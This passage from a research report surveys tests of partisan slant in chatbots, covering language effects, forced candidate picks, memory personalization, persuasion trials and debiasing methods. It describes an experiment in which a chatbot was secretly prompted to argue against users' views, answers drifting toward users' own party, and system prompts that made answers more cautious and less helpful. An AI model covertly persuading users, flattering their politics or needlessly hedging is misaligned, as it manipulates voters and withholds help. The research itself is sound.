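A party that always answered "agree" or "disagree" would be 1 point away from the balanced model, and one that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree" would be 2 points away, whatever their politics. The model would therefore seem closest to the party with the mildest answers. This affects GPT most, because its texts were so often balanced, and may partly explain why the Social Democrats came out closest.

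The team collected the texts through an API, without any conversation history, and had not finished checking the classifier against human readers. The study does show that a model can look moderate on average and still differ sharply from other models on migration or gender, a difference that a single left-right score would hide.

### Asking in another language

An American voter may ask about the election in Spanish, but most tests use English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the language of the prompt matters, using 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics.

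For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers collected ten passages arguing for a position, ten against it and ten in reply to neutral prompts. A simple classifier learned to tell the two sides apart and then placed the neutral passages between them. The average placement is the model's "neutral point" for that topic in that language. If this point moves toward the supporting side in Thai, the model's neutral Thai text more closely resembles its own supporting arguments.

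Only 12% of the variation in the neutral point was systematic. The other 88% came from differences between passages with the same model, language and topic. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation (about 7% of the total), and the choice of model accounted for 12% (between 1% and 2% of the total).

Part of the language effect may come from the translations. Replacing one supposedly neutral word with another, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 on the study's scale, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one set of translations, so they can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the words chosen in it. Their results are still a strong reason to use several wordings in each language.

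The team also graded 12,318 pairs of supporting and opposing passages with a procedure modeled on Anthropic's. The main judge found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, where 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. When a pair was uneven, the supporting side got the better answer 11.5 times as often as the opposing side.

On the three worst topics, "supporting" meant supporting gender policies, migration flows and environmental policies, which in the United States is usually closer to the Democratic side, but the word has no fixed political meaning in the study. The rate of 14.5% is uncertain because the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges. All three judges found problems on the same topics and in the same direction.

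No language leaned consistently one way, so an auditor has to test each topic in each language that matters, rather than test in English and apply a correction for Spanish. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) did this for voting information, asking the default consumer models of six developers in English and Spanish about the time, place and manner of elections. For each state, it added five prompts about past controversies or disputed claims. Such a test can catch a false polling date or a weak source in one language, which a test of partisan tone would miss.

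### Slant as readers perceive it

Most of these tests use a model as the judge. In 2025, Sean Westwood, who had helped build the party version of the Implicit Association Test, worked with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall to collect judgments from people instead. According to Stanford's business school, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. The researchers also asked participants to suggest other questions, and added some of them.

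On 18 of the 30 questions, participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive evidence because Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to say that answers favored their side, while Republicans might complain about any answer that didn't fully match their own views.

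Even so, readers may perceive a slant in a fair answer. For example, they may call an accurate answer left-leaning because Democrats tend to mention the same facts. As with balanced approval, an auditor should combine ratings of perceived slant with paired answers and a separate check of the facts.

The results can also go out of date quickly. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers, reports that participants judged Grok the most left-wing of the models available by late summer 2025. In the Swedish study a year later, a newer Grok was the most conservative of six models on several issues. The studies used different questions in different countries, so comparing them doesn't show how much Grok changed, but the 2025 ratings aren't a reliable guide to Grok in 2026.

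### Forcing the model to choose a candidate

In October 2026, a research team called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races, asking about each race three times. The team used the API with web search on, and the prompt demanded one name and told the model not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, analyzed the public data.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
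|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidate | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican candidate | 29 | 952 |
| Another candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. Grok's figure is a share of answers and excludes refusals, though IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reported it as a share of races. Across all answers, including refusals, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%.

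The two models consistently favored opposite parties, though, as in the other forced-choice tests, even a slight preference could produce such figures.

OpenAI replied that API tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Convovo's check of the consumer apps supports this, since both ChatGPT and Grok refused to answer the same question. But a news site or voter guide that builds a chatbot on the API could still get the partisan answers unless its developers add their own instructions.

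Small changes in the setup had big effects even within the API. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, either could have caused Grok's refusals. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers could neither read nor remove.

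Voters may continue the conversation after a chatbot refuses a request in the app. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, who sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. When Claude declined, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude linked to voter guides.

Taylor had said which side she wanted, so this wasn't necessarily a slant. It would be one if Claude gave a conservative less help with the matching request. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests can't detect that difference because they grade one answer to one prompt. An auditor should therefore write a follow-up message for each side and send it after any refusal.

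### Asking from voters' own accounts

The test closest to real use took place just before the 2026 midterms. Between October 31 and November 3, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent political questions from each participant's own account.

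The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Each was asked four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side) and were not told which answers were given with memory on.

The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary anyway. The researchers calculated

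effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting.

Suppose two answers without memory typically differ by 0.5 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.6. Then only 0.1 of the 0.6 points can be due to memory. The actual result was 0.12 standard deviations, which is also roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The project describes this as more partisan slant, but a larger gap shows only that memory changes the slant and doesn't show in which direction.

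A separate calculation found that, with memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, toward the participant's own party. If the shift was the same size for both parties, memory moved the answers for a Democrat and a Republican about 0.16 points apart. In that case, an auditor who averaged over equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would find no shift, because the two movements would cancel.

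Some individual changes were much larger. For one Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy, ChatGPT's answer scored 0 without memory. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Such recommendations appeared in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

The researchers subtract the model judge's ratings of answers without memory from its ratings of answers with memory, so a constant error, such as rating every answer half a point too far left, cancels out. Any slant that every user receives regardless of memory also cancels out, so the test can't detect it. Details in the text might also reveal to the judge which answers were personalized.

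The results are preliminary, and the shift toward the user's party is less certain than the existence of some effect. The project reports the shift only as significant at the 5% level. If it barely passed that threshold, a repeat of the study would need about 330 participants, rather than 160, for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of the same size (160 × (2.8/1.96)²).

Researchers who can't recruit real users sometimes use synthetic profiles instead. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models synthetic voter profiles before a Japanese election, varying gender, region and policy views over 36,300 observations. This costs much less than recruiting people, and the researcher can change one characteristic at a time. But a short profile in a prompt is a poor substitute for months of conversations, in which politics may have come up only indirectly.

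### What a test of emotional words would miss

The Princeton project found no substantial difference in tone or sources between answers with and without memory. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. A test that counted words for anger, fear or joy would probably have missed the slant that the judges could detect.

Two calm, accurate answers to a question about tariffs could leave a voter with different ideas about whether the tariffs worked, even if both contain the same emotional words or none. For example, one answer might open with higher prices for families and mention new factory jobs near the end, while the other reverses the order and gives the jobs more space.

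An auditor can measure emphasis by splitting an answer into separate claims. People from both parties then mark whether each claim helps the Democratic side, the Republican side or neither. With *d* claims that help Democrats and *r* that help Republicans,

emphasis = (*d* − *r*)/(*d* + *r*).

An answer with three claims that help Democrats and three that help Republicans scores 0, and an answer with four that help Democrats and two that help Republicans scores 0.33. The auditor should also record which side comes first, since the score ignores order. Because the facts on a topic may favor one party, the auditor should compare the score with that of a paired answer or of the answer the same user gets without memory.

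An emotional test is still useful because it can detect escalation, which OpenAI's charged questions produced. A count of claims could miss escalation if the answer listed balanced facts in an inflammatory way. So a flat emotional result shouldn't count as evidence of balanced emphasis, or the reverse.

### Matching tests to failures

| Test | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
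| Anthropic's paired prompts | Better help or fewer refusals for one side | Slant that appears after a follow-up message or with memory on |
| OpenAI's charged questions | Answers that amplify a user's anger or cover one side more | Slant from web search |
| Bruinsma and colleagues' writing tasks | One-sided text on particular issues | Effects of the app and the user's history |
| Amayuelas and colleagues' language comparison | Neutral text that shifts with the prompt's language | Effects of the app |
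| ISD's voter questions | Wrong or poorly sourced voting information, in English or Spanish | Uneven treatment of the parties' policies |
| Westwood and colleagues' reader ratings | Slant that people from both parties notice | Slant that shows only when answers are compared |
| Convovo's forced choice | A consistent preference for one party's candidates | How ordinary answers in the app treat the parties |
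| Algorithms+Elections Project's audit | Answers that shift toward the user's own party | Slant that all users receive |

An auditor doesn't need to run all eight. Three tests would cover the main ways in which a chatbot could favor a party:

1. **Paired questions in the app.** Use new accounts with the default settings and search on. Ask about both parties in calm and charged language, in English and Spanish, with several wordings and a follow-up after any refusal. Score help, refusals, emphasis and emotional tone separately.
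2. **The same questions from real users' accounts.** Recruit Democrats and Republicans, and ask each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Report the two groups separately.
3. **Ratings by people from both parties.** Give them a sample of paired answers from the other two tests, side by side, and check the facts independently.

If these tests find a slant, an API test of the bare model can help find the cause. If the bare model shows the same slant, the developer should look at its training first. If it doesn't, the system prompt, search results, memory and filters are likelier causes, and the developer can switch them off one at a time.

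## Judging how much a slant matters and reducing it

The harm a slanted chatbot does depends on how many people ask it about politics and how much its answers influence them. Both matter when choosing a remedy, because remedies have drawbacks.

### How many Americans ask chatbots about elections

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election, mostly to learn about candidates or issues. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found 40%. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites both figures and attributes the difference to how the question was asked.

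Pew's earlier data suggest that the 40% covers much more than asking a chatbot about the midterms. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that in February 49% of adults used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 13% used them to get news. If 40% of adults had asked a chatbot about the election, that would be about four in five chatbot users (40/49) and three times as many people as used chatbots for news. Chatbot use may have grown after February, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The 40% could include other AI tools, earlier elections or practical questions such as where to vote.

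Other surveys with broader questions also give higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, reported in caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots.

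Pew's 8% is the best estimate for the midterms because Pew asked about them by name in the last weeks of the campaign. The broader figures are more relevant to a slant in answers about taxes or abortion, which may not mention an election.

Political questions are also a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 5.75% involved politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, users asked for a voting recommendation.

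### Covert and open persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far of whether a chatbot can change political opinions without saying that it is trying to. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

One group used a chatbot set up through its system prompt to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

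The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so on that question alone the covert effect could be zero.

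The covert chatbot had less effect than the open one partly because it rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among people who received at least one argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

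Neither condition closely matches an ordinary partisan slant. The covert condition could understate the effect, because a slanted chatbot doesn't need to find a way to bring up politics when the user has just asked about the Republican Party. The open condition almost certainly overstates it, because a sustained argument is much stronger than a paragraph that is slightly less warm toward one party.

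We can still use the two results for a rough calculation:

shift among all voters = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached.

| Voters reached | If they shift by 1 point | If they shift by 21 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.08 points | 1.7 points |
| 40% | 0.4 points | 8.4 points |

The right-hand column isn't a realistic forecast for votes between the parties. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. In the American trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes with a chatbot trying to change people's support for a candidate moved that support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The calculation also assumes that every chatbot pushes the same way, but the GPT and Grok models in Convovo's test favored opposite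 parties.

The ordinary slants in current chatbots probably change few votes, though even a shift of a few tenths of a point could decide a very close race. Deliberate persuasion is a more serious risk. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. This ranking measures how persuasive the models are when told to persuade, not how slanted their normal answers are.

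A company that tried covert persuasion might also lose users. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instruction restrained and changed only the system prompt, so a company that trained a model to persuade might do better.

### Do chatbots change feelings toward the parties?

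Most persuasion experiments measure opinions on policy or support for a candidate, and few measure how people feel about the other side. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) comes closer by also measuring "democratic reciprocity" toward political opponents. Its persuasive messages moderated some people's policy attitudes, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on reciprocity.

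Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports an experiment in which people felt less animosity toward the opposing side when they believed a political message came from AI. The experiment varied who people thought the messenger was, so it doesn't show what an angrier or warmer message would do. In the candidate experiments that PsyPost describes, the chatbot persuaded some Trump supporters to view Kamala Harris more favorably, but it also used arguments and facts, so its tone may not explain the change.

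*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations designed to weaken people's views reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, while conversations designed to strengthen them had no corresponding effect. This is another reason to doubt that chatbots easily make partisans more extreme. However, a chatbot might increase people's anger at a party without increasing their confidence in their beliefs, or the reverse.

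None of these experiments tests whether emotional tone by itself changes people's feelings toward the parties, and nobody appears to have published one that does. The best related evidence comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. These results don't rule out a separate effect of tone.

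A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a chatbot's emotional language polarizes its users. Two groups would read the same claims about a party, one in calm language and the other in angry language, and then rate how each party makes them feel. The experiment would need about 1,570 people per group (2 × 7.84/0.1²) to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Until someone runs it, claims that such language polarizes users are speculation, although they may be correct.

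### Training a model to treat both sides alike

A company may want its chatbot to be fair even without proof that votes have changed. The most developed remedy for uneven tone is Political Consistency Training, from Phan and colleagues. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

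The training uses two judges, both run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 500 prompts for each:

- The sentiment judge compares an answer with two prewritten answers on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. It gives a score from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and 3 earns the most reward. It also gives a second score, from 0 to 2, for whether the answer is helpful.
- The helpfulness judge scores answers to other prompts from 0, for a refusal or extreme hedging, to 5, for a direct and thoughtful answer.

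Training that rewards only balance can teach a model to hedge, refuse or present both sides of everything, even when the user asked for an argument for one side. If training rewards only helpfulness, the model can learn to adopt whatever stance the prompt suggests, and it may still use harsher language about one side.

On the sentiment prompts, Phan and colleagues therefore multiply the two rewards:

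reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness.

These made-up numbers show why they don't add them:

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| One-sided | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Balanced and helpful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.81 |

With addition, the evasive answer would earn 61% as much as the good one. With multiplication it earns only 12%, so evasion hardly pays.

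After training, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on Sentiment Consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on Helpfulness Consistency. A model judge scores Sentiment Consistency by comparing the rhetoric in paired answers. On Anthropic's paired prompts, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 82% to 98% and its refusals fell from 4% to zero. These results are useful because the prompts differ substantially from the ones used in training.

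The tone probably did improve, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The training judge and the test judge used the same list of 38 rhetorical techniques, so the model may partly have learned to avoid those particular techniques. Phan and colleagues reduced this problem by using GPT-5.5 instead of Gemini as the test judge, but they did not have Democrats and Republicans rate the answers. Their definition of balance also depends on the prewritten answers. If the right-leaning answer on a topic is extreme and the left-leaning one is mild, the midpoint between them leans right.

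An even-handed tone didn't make the model politically centrist. When Phan and colleagues had it choose between policy proposals, its position moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Mitt Romney is at +9.5. A company that wants an assistant with balanced policy preferences would need to do more than change its tone.

### Finding a partisan direction inside a model

Researchers can also intervene while a model is running, without retraining it. Tam did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). As the model processes text, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Tam recorded them for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each author's party from the activations.

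At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.945, which means that it scores a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic tweet 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. AUC and accuracy measure different things, but these results suggest that the model contains more partisan information than its direct answers show.

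The probe also defines a direction, *w*, in the space of activations. To remove it, one subtracts the part of the activations *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*,

where *w* has length 1. To amplify it, Tam instead pushed the activations toward the Republican or the Democratic end.

Tam tried this on 150 unfinished sentences about politics. The model described Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" when pushed left and as "the radical left" when pushed right. With the direction removed, it gave a bland description of his job. The push changed the text's stance and emotional tone. It also made the model invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians, such as the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, which would be a serious defect in a public chatbot.

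The control is less precise than it appears from these examples. Given the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would", the model produced arguments against repeal whichever way Tam pushed it. On "packing" the Supreme Court, the results were roughly the opposite of what one would expect. Pushing the model left produced a supposed warning against packing from Barack Obama, and pushing it right produced a defense of its legality.

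Removing the direction didn't make every answer neutral. The model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative criticism, and its answer on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the remaining slant may be spread throughout the model's parameters, that partisanship may involve several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the information the intervention removed.

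The direction also represents which party's politicians wrote a text, not which emotions the model associates with each party. A Republican's angry tweet about Democrats and a Republican's proud tweet about Republicans should both fall on the Republican side. Removing the direction could therefore change those associations a lot or hardly at all.

### System prompts, refusals and memory

Adding a system prompt takes much less work than either of these methods. Phan and colleagues tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for Claude by adding them to requests to Claude Opus 4.7. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two barely changed. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partly helpful, so the gain in balance seems to have come largely from more cautious answers.

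This trade-off may be reasonable for some companies. If the chatbot becomes more careful, a user who asks for a neutral explanation loses little, but a student who needs a persuasive debate speech loses quite a lot. The score doesn't measure how often each case occurs.

Refusals prevent slanted answers, but models with similar refusal rates can differ greatly in how evenly they treat the two sides. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts, Grok 4.3 refused 10% of requests and scored 53% for even-handedness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8% and scored 91%.

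Users can switch off memory, which should remove the small shift toward their own party that the Algorithms+Elections Project measured in ChatGPT, but not any slant that all users receive. Switching it off can also make an individual answer less balanced. For one Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, the judges rated the answer 0 with memory on and −1.5, favoring the Democratic side, with memory off.

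| Remedy | Effect on associations | Effect on tone | A sign of overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Possible, because it changes the parameters | Makes paired answers more alike | Harsher language about the side the model used to favor |
| Removing a partisan direction | Possible while the intervention is on | Neutral on some prompts, still slanted on others | A lean toward the other side, or confusion about what the parties stand for |
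| System prompt | None on the parameters; it changes what the model writes under those instructions | More balanced, often more cautious | Caveats on plain facts, or a slant the other way |
| Refusal | None | No substantive answer to assess | Refusals of factual questions, or more refusals for the formerly favored side |
| Switching off memory | None on the parameters | No substantial difference found | Loss of useful context about the user |

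### Recognizing overcorrection

A remedy overcorrects when it replaces one slant with another or sacrifices accuracy to make two answers look alike. A test that reports only the size of a difference can easily miss the first problem. Suppose a model expresses anger in 17% of its answers about Democrats and 22% of those about Republicans, and a remedy swaps the two figures. The slant has reversed, but the gap is still 5 points, so a score that ignores direction, such as Sentiment Consistency, would show no change.

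An auditor should therefore report the direction of the difference for each topic, with a confidence interval, before and after trying to reduce the slant. The sentiment judge in Political Consistency Training at least penalizes a lean to either side, which should discourage simple reversals.

To detect a loss of accuracy, the auditor needs questions with known answers, some inconvenient for Democrats and some for Republicans. Both sets are needed because a remedy could reduce accuracy on only one of them. If a chatbot answered the questions correctly before the remedy but adds doubtful counterclaims afterward, it has become less neutral by the editorial standard, even if its paired answers now match better.

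### No emotional profile before and after

Nobody appears to have measured the emotions a model associates with each party before and after any of these remedies. The closest work is Phan and colleagues' test of how Qwen3-14B values the lives of people from different groups. They had the model choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from these groups, then calculated how many people from one group it treated as equal to a given number from another.

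For political orientations, the average distance from equal value fell from 1.45 to 0.68 after training. The scale is logarithmic, so the typical group's value differed from that of moderates by a factor of about 28 before training (10^1.45) and about 5 afterward (10^0.68). This suggests the training changed more than the wording of answers to political requests. But none of the 14 groups is a party, and they include fascists and communists as well as liberals and conservatives. The test also measures value rather than anger, fear or trust.

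Llama 3.1 8B would be a good place to start, because Abramski and colleagues have already computed a profile for a compressed copy of it and Tam has located a partisan direction in it. Researchers could collect its free associations and have it write about both parties, once normally and once with that direction removed. They should also remove a random direction of similar strength, because any disturbance to the activations might change the profile.

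If the written answers became more even while the emotional profile stayed lopsided, developers could reduce a slant without changing the associations. If both changed, and the random direction didn't have the same effect, that would be some of the first causal evidence that a model's emotional associations with the parties and its writing about them have a common cause.
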